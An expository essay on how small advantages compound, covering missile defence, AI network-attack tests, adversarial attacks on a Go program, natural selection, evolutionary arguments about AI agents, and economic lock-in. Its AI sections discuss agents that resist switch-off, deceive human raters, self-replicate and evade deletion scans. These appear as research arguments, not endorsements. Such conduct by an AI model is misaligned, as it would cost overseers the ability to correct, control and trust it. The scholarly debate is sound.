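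A defence against conventional attack can let more missiles through and still succeed. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, and roughly half of them failed on their own. The American Physical Society estimates that Israel and its allies intercepted 60 to 80% of the rest. About ten hit their targets and did little damage, so the defence counted as a success. Iron Dome, Israel's system against short-range rockets, reportedly stops 80 to 90% of those it engages. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* warns against treating such results as evidence for Golden Dome, the much larger American system that President Trump announced in May 2025. He put its cost at $175 billion, according to Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle*. Moric (2025), in *Dome of Delusion*, quotes his promise of "forever ending" the missile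 threat.

A leaky defence could still save lives. If 100 warheads are heading for 100 cities, stopping 90 saves 90 cities, and because saving lives is an absolute goal, each interception counts equally. But the enemy can respond by launching more warheads. To get ten through, it needs to launch 100 against a defence that stops 90%, and 1,000 against one that stops 99%. The American Physical Society says fear of missile defences was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union each deployed more than 10,000 strategic warheads during the Cold War, and links current Russian and Chinese weapons programmes to the same fear.

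### Disarming first strikes

In a disarming first strike, an attacker tries to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. Here the attacker is the one who must be nearly perfect, because the enemy can retaliate with any weapon that survives.

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and four submarines at sea. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher and a 90% chance of sinking each submarine, all independently, it has only a 24% chance of destroying everything. If better surveillance raises the chance of destroying each launcher to 99.9%, the chance of destroying everything rises to 59%. A gain of less than one percentage point per launcher more than doubles the attacker's chance of complete success. Even so, few leaders would accept the remaining 41% risk of nuclear retaliation.

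Strategists disagree about how close real attackers could get. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that more accurate missiles and better sensors were making nuclear forces much easier to find and destroy. An attacker that secretly learned how to track one submarine could probably track the others too, so the four chances would not be independent.

A modest missile defence looks more threatening when combined with a first strike. Against 1,000 warheads, a defence that stops 90% lets 100 through. But if a first strike has already destroyed 990 of them, the same defence lets one through on average and stops all ten survivors 35% of the time. The American Physical Society accepts that governments may value a limited defence partly because it could make a pre-emptive attack easier. This helps explain why rivals build more missiles in response.

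### AI and the way in

Software now carries out some network attacks without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which AI models tried to take over a simulated company network, the institute's hardest so far. Unlike an earlier test network, this one had no deliberate weaknesses for the models to find.

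*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed the test every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the test network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168.

A model can go from never completing an attack to always completing it without an equally large jump in skill, because an attack is a chain of steps and the attacker has to get all of them right. If an attack had 30 steps, a model that managed each step 90% of the time would complete it in 4% of runs, and one that managed each step 99% of the time would complete it in 74%. One failed step ruins a run, but the attacker can start again, so even a 4% chance per run becomes a 71% chance of at least one success over 30 runs.

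The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Defenders who notice an intruder partway through an attack can still stop it. A network's owner can also run the same model against the network first and fix the weaknesses it finds. The advantage then depends on whether the owner or the attacker searches first, and on how quickly the owner can make repairs.

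### Closing a gap completely

Searching a program for flaws always leaves some doubt about whether any remain. Formal verification removes that doubt for a specific property by proving mathematically that the program has it. This used to take experts years, so hardly anyone did it.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the usual defences are no longer sufficient because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026), the proofs guarantee that 239 of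 these test programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never check them all.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Nobody has to read them, because a small program, the proof checker, rejects any invalid step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had pointed out that this makes proofs an ideal task for AI, since made-up arguments do no harm if the checker rejects them. Claude also had to deal with real bugs on the way, including hundreds that fuzz testing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

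A proof cuts the remaining gap to zero within its scope, which helps the defender far more than another 0.1% of coverage would. But these proofs rely on a model of the processor and operating system, and a program proven never to crash can still give a wrong answer. An attacker can also use a stolen password to break into a network that runs only proven software. After closing one gap, the defender has to work on the next weakest point.

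### How weaker opponents beat superhuman Go programs

A player can have the same problem as a network. A Go program may play superbly in almost every position it meets but very badly in a few kinds. Ordinary opponents seldom reach those positions, so the bad play barely affects its average performance.

In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed that this was true of KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. They trained another program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games, though it lost to human amateurs. The attacking program won mainly by letting KataGo surround a small group of its stones and then surrounding KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo did not defend its stones until it was too late to save them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

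These results form a cycle, like rock-paper-scissors. KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. An Elo rating can't represent this, because it gives each player one number. It also doesn't measure exploitability, which the poker researchers calculated by looking for the opponent that would beat a player by the most.

KataGo's developers added positions of this type to its training. In 2024 another team, including some of the same researchers, tested that fix and two others, which were repeated training against new attackers and a different kind of neural network. The changes helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat all three versions in most games. Go has too many positions for a program to practise them all, so removing one weakness doesn't show that there are no others.

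### Herd immunity

Some attacks need more than one opening because they have to spread, so partial coverage can be enough to defend against them. A virus that infects one unvaccinated person does little harm to a population if it can't reach many others.

As in the earlier vaccine example, an outbreak ends once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If each case would infect R others in a population with no immunity, the share of people who are immune has to exceed

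1 − 1/R.

For a disease with R = 3, the threshold is 67%. With 80% of people immune, each case infects 0.6 others, and an outbreak that starts with one case ends after an average of 2.5 cases. An attacker that needed only one opening would have 20 in every 100 people, but here immune neighbours protect most of those 20. A computer worm can die out in the same way if enough owners install the patch.

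For measles, with R = 15, the threshold is 93%. A vaccine that protects 95% of recipients then has to reach about 98% of people, so even this more forgiving defence can leave little room for gaps.

The formula also assumes that people mix evenly. If 95% of a country is immune to measles and the other 5% are spread evenly, outbreaks die out. But if that 5% all live in towns that hold a tenth of the population, only half the people in those towns are immune. Each case there infects 7.5 others, and measles spreads through the towns although the national average is above the threshold.

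## Natural selection of slightly better variants

A slightly better variant of an organism spreads because it leaves slightly more copies of itself in each generation than its rivals do. This advantage compounds over generations, so even a tiny one can lead to fixation, the point at which the variant has replaced all its rivals. But a new variant usually starts as a single copy, and it often dies out by chance before its advantage adds up.

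### The chance of taking over

Suppose a population always has N members, each with one copy of its genes, as bacteria have. Each member of the next generation is a copy of one parent, drawn at random, and carriers of the better variant are 1 + s times as likely to be that parent as the others are. If n members carry the variant at the start, it reaches fixation with a probability of about

(1 − e^(−2sn)) / (1 − e^(−2sN)).

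The geneticist Motoo Kimura published this formula in 1962. The table compares a variant with a 1% advantage (s = 0.01) to one with no advantage, whose chance of taking over equals its starting share, n/N.

| Population | Starting copies | Takes over with a 1% advantage | Takes over with no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 86% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 99.995% | 5% |
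| 50 | 1 | 3.1% | 2% |
| 50 | 25 | 62% | 50% |

In the large population, a single new variant with a 1% advantage takes over about 200 times as often as one with no advantage, but it still fails 49 times out of 50. A single carrier leaves 1.01 copies on average, yet 36% of the time it leaves none. If p is the chance that its line lasts, then

1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p),

because the line dies out only if none of the copies starts a lasting line. For small s the solution is p ≈ 2s, or 2% here. With 100 starting copies, all 100 lines would have to die out, which happens 14% of the time. This is gambler's ruin with copies instead of coins.

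In a population of 50, a variant with a 1% advantage does only slightly better than chance. Even if it starts as half the population, it dies out 38% of the time.

### How long a takeover takes

Once luck no longer matters, the ratio of the better variant's numbers to all the others' grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation, where s is its advantage. Going from a 1% share to a 99% share changes that ratio from 1:99 to 99:1, a 9,801-fold increase. This takes about 920 generations with a 1% advantage and about 9,200 with a 0.1% advantage.

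The takeover is hard to notice at first. After 230 generations, a quarter of the time it takes, the better variant still makes up only 9% of the population.

### The drift barrier

Biologists call the random changes in a variant's share genetic drift. According to *GTDrift*, a variant behaves as if it made no difference when N × s is below 1, where N is the effective population size (the size of an idealised population with as much drift as the real one). The biologist Michael Lynch called this limit the drift barrier. In the population of 50, a 1% advantage (s = 0.01) gives N × s = 0.5, which is below the barrier.

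Below the barrier, selection also fails to remove slightly harmful variants. A new variant 1% worse than the rest takes over a population of 50 about 1.2% of the time, compared with 2% for a neutral one. In a population of 10,000 it practically never does.

The barrier therefore leaves a lasting optimality gap. Near a flat maximum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so a population 100 times as large gets only about ten times as close to the peak. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* estimates an effective population of 90 to 280 million for two kinds of single-celled ciliates and 8 to 14 million for two yeasts. An advantage of one part in 50 million would exceed the barrier in the ciliates but not in the yeasts.

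Mutation rates support the idea, since they fall as population size rises. *Wanted* cites a study in which this relationship accounted for about 80% of the variation in mutation rates across cellular life. The evidence on genome size is mixed. Crustacean species with small populations have larger genomes than their closest relatives, but *Mammals with Small Populations Do Not Exhibit Larger Genomes* reports that a similar pattern in mammals disappeared once the analysis allowed for shared ancestry.

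Selection can also lead away from the highest fitness peak. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) describes an effect that biologists call survival of the flattest. Suppose type A leaves 10% more offspring than type B, but mutations ruin 20% of A's offspring and only 5% of B's. A leaves 0.88 healthy offspring for every 0.95 that B leaves, so B wins. A type on a broad, low peak can beat one on a tall, narrow peak because its mutated offspring still do fairly well.

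### Competition between improvements

Kimura's formula covers one better variant at a time, but in a large population several can spread at once. Suppose one birth in 100,000 brings a new variant with a 1% advantage. In a population of 10,000, such a variant appears every ten generations, but most are lost by chance while still rare, and one that survives appears about every 500 generations. It takes more than 900 generations to spread through the whole population, so the next successful variant usually arrives before the last one has finished spreading.

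Bacteria copy themselves without mixing their genes, so improvements that arise in different cells can't easily combine, and the cells' descendants have to compete. McDonald (2019), in *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, calls the resulting slowdown in adaptation clonal interference. If a variant with a 1% advantage has reached 40% of the population when a rival with a 2% advantage gets established, the first variant will lose unless its own line gains another improvement. Its advantage over the original type stops helping once the rival becomes its main competitor.

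*Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks* reports that in three yeast experiments, 63% of the mutations that became common enough to detect later declined, and 36% died out. Detectable variants had already survived the early stage when chance often eliminates rare ones, so most of these losses were due to fitter rivals. Of the mutations that exceeded 10% frequency, 91% occurred in the same cell as at least one other.

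### Lenski's bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from almost identical cells. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture to a fresh flask with the same food, and the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. At that rate, a variant with a 1% advantage needs about four and a half months to grow from 1% to 99% of the population. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations to trace mutations later. According to *Bacterial evolution during human infection*, the experiment has passed 75,000 generations.

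After 50,000 generations, the bacteria grew about 70% faster than their ancestor when the two competed directly. Several improvements could spread at once. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* reports prominent interference in nine of the 12 populations. *Competition and fixation of cohorts of adaptive mutations under Fisher geometrical model* describes one population in which researchers followed 42 mutations and found that groups of them rose together and reached fixation at the same time. Some mutations in such a group may contribute little and spread only because of the others.

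In some populations, two families of bacteria lived side by side for more than 10,000 generations while new mutations kept taking over within each family. If only general fitness mattered, a 0.1% lead would have taken one family from a 1% share to 99% in that time. To coexist, the two would have had to stay almost exactly equal in fitness while both kept changing, which is hard to believe.

### How a slightly worse type survives

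The likely explanation is that each family did better when it was rare. In one of Lenski's populations, one type grows faster on the sugar the researchers supply, and the other does better on substances the first excretes. When the second type is rare, each of its cells has plenty of this food, so its share rises. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection.

To see how much protection this gives, suppose type A's advantage over type B is

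1% + 10% × (0.5 − x),

where x is A's share of the population. At equal shares A is 1% better. But when A has 90% of the population, it is 3% worse, because B has its special food almost to itself. The shares settle at 60% for A and 40% for B, and B never disappears.

If A improves until it is 6% better at equal shares, it still has a 1% advantage when B is almost gone, so it takes over completely. A niche preserves the weaker type only if the benefit of being rare exceeds its disadvantage at equal shares.

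*Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* describes widespread interference among yeasts but casts doubt on whether stable coexistence in separate niches is as common as Lenski's bacteria suggest.

### Hendrycks's argument about AI

Natural selection can happen without genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for it: individuals differ, descendants resemble their ancestors, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI agents will meet all three, because companies will run many different agents, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that perform best.

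Hendrycks then argues that this competition will make the most influential agents selfish, meaning that their behaviour helps them spread at the expense of people, whether or not they intend it. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it, the second agent has more options and so will generally perform better. An agent that is hard to switch off, or that merely appears useful, may also outlast one that is easy to replace.

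Small advantages are more worrying when generations are short. If selfish agents spread 1% faster per generation, they need about 920 generations to go from a 1% share to 99%. That would take two and a half years at one generation a day, or 38 days at one an hour. Hendrycks expects some AI generations to be much shorter than an hour.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that selfishness is an advantage. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. In their view, people control which AI systems get copied, so AI is a domesticated species. Selection produces selfish creatures when nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

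Boudry and Friederich cite aviation as a competitive market that worked well. Airlines compete fiercely, but passengers and regulators care about crashes, so a better safety record is an advantage. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and engineers don't fully understand how it works. They also warn that domesticated does not mean safe, since breeders have produced fighting dogs and armies may want dangerous AI.

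Hendrycks anticipated the point about breeding. He replies that companies are hardly free to choose, because they must stay competitive, and a company that breeds unselfish agents may lose to one that doesn't. This is persuasive if customers can't detect the selfish behaviour or don't mind it. If they can detect it and do mind, as with plane crashes, competition favours the company with unselfish agents.

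Selection may also stop at a mixture of behaviours. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a model in which AI lineages grow fastest in the long run when some of their behaviour benefits people and some is self-directed. In a simplified example, helpful behaviour doubles a lineage's numbers in good years and halves them in bad years, self-directed behaviour does the opposite, and good and bad years are equally common. A lineage with only one behaviour doesn't grow over time, because 2 × ½ = 1. A lineage split evenly between the two grows by 25% every year.

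### Where AI agents differ from bacteria

A new mutation starts in one cell, but a company can give a new agent to a million users on its first day, so early bad luck matters much less. Luck enters through testing instead. Suppose one agent completes 51% of tasks and another 50%. A company that tries each on 100 tasks will pick the better one only about 56% of the time. With 10,000 tasks each, it will do so about 92% of the time. The number of test tasks plays the same role as population size, and an improvement too small for the tests to detect is below the company's drift barrier.

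Improvements also spread between lineages. Boudry and Friederich note that companies borrow ideas from competitors, and that open-source models make this easier. Two improvements that would have to compete in bacteria can therefore be combined in one agent, so interference slows progress less, and a useful trait can become universal without any single lineage winning.

Designers can also make large changes on purpose. Under the equation for p, a new variant that starts as a single copy survives 31% of the time if it has a 20% advantage, compared with 2% for a 1% advantage. AI can also pass on what it has learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) examines how inheriting acquired improvements changes the speed of adaptation.

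Without mutation, natural selection raises average fitness in each generation by the variance of fitness divided by its mean, a result that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. This guarantee disappears if AI systems design their own successors. Harris models this case by replacing random mutation with a branching tree in which each program designs its successors and people decide how much computing power each one gets. Fitness can then fall indefinitely, for example if each program designs only one successor, slightly worse than itself, so that people have nothing better to choose.

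Harris shows that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of faithful copies. But high fitness is desirable only if fitness is measured well. If people rate the programs, for example, one that deserves 90 points but gains 5 more by deceiving them beats an honest program that deserves 94. Harris concludes that selection would then increase both ability and deception, and suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. His model leaves out communication between AI systems.

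### An experiment with AI agents in a market

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection directly in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent solved the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten version of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents.

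In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, mistakes were free, but agents paid one unit for each token (roughly a word or part of a word) they wrote. A third, neutral version had no money and removed two agents at random each round. The table shows averages over ten runs of each.

| Version | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Final agents from the leading founder |
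|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 47% |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 32% |

Nobody rewarded wrong answers in the second market. Accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and got more answers right. In 1972 George Price published an equation that covers this case. If f is an agent's fitness, f̄ is the average fitness and z is any trait, then

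change in average z = covariance of f/f̄ and z + average change in z during copying.

If accurate agents tend to go bankrupt, the covariance is negative, so accuracy falls even though the market puts no price on it. The neutral runs give a rough estimate of the last term. Rewriting the instructions at random seemed to make agents more accurate, though with ten runs this could be due to chance.

In eight of the ten runs with a charge per token, all the final agents descended from one founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. But these runs did not test small advantages. An agent that used 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that used fewer than 100 could not go bankrupt. With only 20 agents, an advantage of 1 or 2% would have been far below the drift barrier.

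The result weakens the comparison with dog breeding somewhat. People set the rules of the market, yet they bred a trait that no customer would want. None of the agents knew the payment rule or received feedback, so they could not have planned this outcome. But anyone who checked the answers would have noticed the problem, and the agents became useless rather than power-hungry. Pilgrim and colleagues expect such effects where nobody can or does verify the work.

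### Breeding and escape

*Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, makes a distinction similar to Boudry and Friederich's. It contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. The two groups agree that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision would be dangerous, but disagree about how close such systems are.

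Müller and his co-authors object that breeders choose farm animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have become much stronger without becoming harder to control. That is weak evidence about agents with access to bank accounts and computer networks, since a chess program can only choose moves. Boudry's other example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is closer to such agents because it is a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. Even there, people chose the tests that decide which agents produce successors.

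In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that even careful breeding can go wrong because people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour and may miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has only a 1% chance of revealing it. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without an explicit prompt and by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) say regulators can't apply the breeder–ecosystem distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

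An escaped population would be hard to remove because an imperfect clean-up selects for resistance, as antibiotics do in bacteria. Suppose a million copies are running and one in 10,000 can evade a scan that deletes all the others. The scan removes 99.99% of them, but the 100 that remain can all evade it, and so can their descendants.

Boudry accepts this and expects an arms race without a final winner. He notes that defenders have dealt with computer viruses for decades without a catastrophe. But most computer viruses copy themselves without variation and so don't evolve, which makes their record a poor guide to programs that could improve as they spread.

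## Compounding growth and catching up

A bacterial variant with a steady 1% advantage takes over because its lead compounds at the same rate every generation. Countries and companies also grow by reinvesting what they have, but their growth rate may rise or fall as they get bigger. A small lead between them can therefore grow rapidly, stay the same or fade.

### Three growth laws

Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 21% a year while the other grows by 20%. The ratio of their sizes grows by only about 0.83% a year, so the first takes more than 83 years to become twice as large as the second. By then the slower economy has grown about four-millionfold, and some limit would probably have stopped the growth of both long before. If both grow at the same steady rate, an economy that starts 1% larger stays 1% larger.

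Growth is faster than exponential if the growth rate rises with size. The simplest case is dx/dt = x², where doubling the size also doubles the growth rate. An economy of size x₀ at the start then has size

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t),

which becomes infinite at t = 1/x₀. No real economy can do that, so the law can hold only for a while. An economy that starts at 1.01 is twice as large as one that starts at 1 by t = 0.98, and about 50 times as large by t = 0.9899.

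Under diminishing returns, the proportional growth rate falls as size rises. For example, if dx/dt = √x, then x(t) = (√x₀ + t/2)². The table shows a leader that starts 1% ahead.

| Follower's size | Lead if dx/dt = √x | Lead if dx/dt = x | Lead if dx/dt = x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 1% | 11% |
| 50 | 0.14% | 1% | 98% |
| 99 | 0.1% | 1% | About 50 times as large |

Under all three laws, the follower stays about 0.01 units of time behind. A fixed delay matters more over time if growth is speeding up and less if it is slowing down.

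### Increasing returns and lock-in

A product's lead can also compound if the product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, a property economists call increasing returns. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that chance events can then lock a market into a technology that isn't the best.

Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example of Arthur's basic model. Half of all buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each buyer gets 10 units of value from their favourite and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier buyer of the same technology. Once A is more than 20 buyers ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and nobody buys B again.

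Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with each buyer, as in gambler's ruin. If 51% of buyers prefer A, the formula for that game gives A about a 70% chance of taking the whole market and B about a 30% chance.

The opposite happens when a technology gets worse with use, as hydroelectric power does once engineers have dammed the best rivers. Arthur (1983) explains in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that a lead then drives buyers to the rival, so the two share the market. If each earlier buyer subtracts 0.1 in the example, neither technology gets more than 21 buyers ahead.

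Arthur also described a market whose buyers end up wishing they had all chosen a different technology. Technology A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 per buyer, while B is worth 4 and gains 0.3. The first buyer chooses A, and so does every later buyer. After 90 buyers, A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if they had all chosen it.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that somebody could profit by preventing this. A company that owned B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. Puffert answers that this strategy requires someone to know early on that B will turn out better, and people often don't.

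### Does lock-in happen in real markets?

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued that it won because typing schools first taught eight-finger typing on it, and that it then kept out better designs. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that the Dvorak keyboard is at most 2 to 6% more efficient. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts the difference at about 10%. Even a 10% gain would probably not repay the cost of retraining typists, so QWERTY is weak evidence of a costly mistake.

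British coal wagons are a better example. They remained small until the mid-20th century, although larger ones would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%, according to a study that Puffert cites. Collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most owners had switched. The small wagons stayed in use until the government nationalised both the railways and the mines.

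Leads in high-tech markets seem less durable. Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009), in *Does Quality Win?*, studied 19 product categories and found that the market leader changed often, usually soon after another brand became the best. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Quality Drives the Rise and Fall of High-Tech Products* reports that leaders in these markets kept their lead for 3.8 years on average, from two years for web browsers to 5.5 for operating systems. Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2014) found that better products usually came to dominate within three to five years of entering.

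Ratchford (2009), in *Quality May Not Win*, called the evidence for software compelling but pointed to a large body of theory in which network effects keep better products out. Gretz and Basuroy (2013), in *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, used data on American video games to study how the balance between quality and network effects depends on a product generation's life cycle.

These findings are easier to reconcile if the outcome depends on how many people must switch together. A person can change web browsers alone, but a railway that changes the width of its track can no longer run trains onto its neighbours' lines. More than half of the world's railways still use the width that George Stephenson took from a coal tramway, although engineers have usually preferred a wider one.

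### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies the x² law to countries and is openly speculative. Output has doubled roughly every 30 years in recent history, partly because a country can't quickly turn money into more workers. If AI and robots could do all human work, a country could spend extra output on more labour, which would produce still more output, and growth would accelerate. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect a large acceleration.

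If countries did not trade, the largest would eventually outgrow all the others. With trade, the size of the trading bloc matters instead. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if everyone had the same technology, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of pulling ahead under this law.

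Suppose a bloc starts with 55% of world output and stops trading with the rest of the world, and both sides follow the x² law. By the time the bloc has 90%, it has grown 36-fold and the rest have grown almost fivefold. The rest are much richer than before but have far less power relative to the bloc.

Forethought suggests that leadership in AI could lift the United States' share of world output above 50%. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The American share can't rise eightfold from 25%, but it would reach about 73% if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

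No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would hurt every economy. Advanced computer chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML. Forethought imagines a break in trade that reduces every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would keep that share, and if its economy doubled every few weeks, it would regain its earlier output in less than two doublings. It might get better terms just by threatening to cut off trade.

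Members of a winning bloc might also fear that it would split again. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may prefer not to form the bloc. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

A lead might also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that controlled most of the rest would stay ahead even after others had copied all its technology.

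A single company would find this harder. Forethought supposes that a company has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. Nine doublings would take the company to $512 trillion. They would take nine months at one doubling a month, but nine years at one a year, which was Forethought's estimate for the period soon after AI can do all human work. Forethought later came to think faster doubling was more plausible. Within nine years, rivals would probably catch up in AI, and governments would have time to intervene.

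### How followers catch up

Forethought considers copying the most serious objection. Imitation is easier than invention, which is one reason Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training techniques. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1 made such systems easier to reproduce, because it showed how performance improved with more computing at the time of use.

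Trade spreads technology too. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by selling their services abroad. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, and the German government could tax the profits from those robots because they would be in Germany. Such sales benefit each company but shrink the country's lead. Forethought therefore concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, or a bloc of allies might, to hold back authoritarian rivals.

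Copying helps less when growth is fast. If output doubles every D years and a follower copies everything after a delay of L years, the leader stays 2^(L/D) times as large as the follower. With a doubling every 30 years, a ten-year delay leaves the leader 26% larger. With a doubling every month, a six-month delay leaves the leader 64 times as large.

The LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* centers on whether the delay would shrink as growth sped up. A critic who had worked on AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, argued that human engineers would still take months or years to reverse-engineer a new product, even if the leader was inventing 100 times as fast as people do now. At that rate, the leader would make 50 years of ordinary progress in six months. The critic also argued that leaks would stop once AI systems had replaced the people who knew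 the secrets.

Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as much as inventing, since a copier starts with more clues. That is true if both sides have equally good AI, but the critic was assuming that the follower's AI was months behind. Davidson accepted that a six-month gap could then be too large to overcome by copying. But he thought followers might recover if AI progress levelled off while the leader still needed years to build its factories. Companies such as ASML could also demand a large share of the profits by threatening to wait and deal with the runner-up. The critic expected the leader to get around this, for example by hiring away ASML's staff and suppliers.

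Rivals can also join forces. If a leader has 40% of world output and three rivals have 20% each, the leader outgrows each of them under the x² law. If the three trade freely with each other and exclude the leader, together they have 60% and outgrow it.

Whether a lead grows or fades therefore depends on the growth law, on how long copying takes compared with the doubling time, and on whether the leader can stop others from copying or combining. For AI developers, the time a rival takes to match a new model gives some indication of how long copying takes.

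### The cost of keeping one's values

If small leads compound, any goal other than growth may be a handicap. A country that spends 1% of its output on art or on caring for the elderly has a little less to reinvest than one that doesn't.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson works out an extreme case. Colonists with different goals spread from star to star. Whoever reaches a star first owns it, and nobody can enforce a claim to one in advance. After long enough, the colonists at the front are those who gave up everything that slowed them down. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy fuel and leaves the slow-burning trunks. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he stresses that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

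The handicap might be tiny, though, because a patient civilisation can expand at full speed and wait to use its stars for other goals until the frontier has moved on. Its spacecraft would only have to carry some extra instructions, which might slow them by one part in a trillion. Error-correcting codes could keep those instructions from changing between copies.

How much being slower matters depends on the distances. Suppose two civilisations start 10 light years apart and one is slower by a fraction c. Even in the direction away from its rival, the slower one arrives first only up to about 10/c light years from home. If c is 1%, that is about 1,000 light years, a small part of our galaxy, and the faster one gets nearly everything else. If c is one part in a trillion, it is 10 trillion light years. The expansion of the universe puts anything beyond some billions of light years out of reach,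 so the two would share the reachable stars almost equally. The shift from a nearly equal split to the faster one getting nearly everything begins at a handicap of roughly one part in a billion.

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers a similar idea for AI, that whatever an AI with harmful goals could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much. The name comes from games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in these games, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy.

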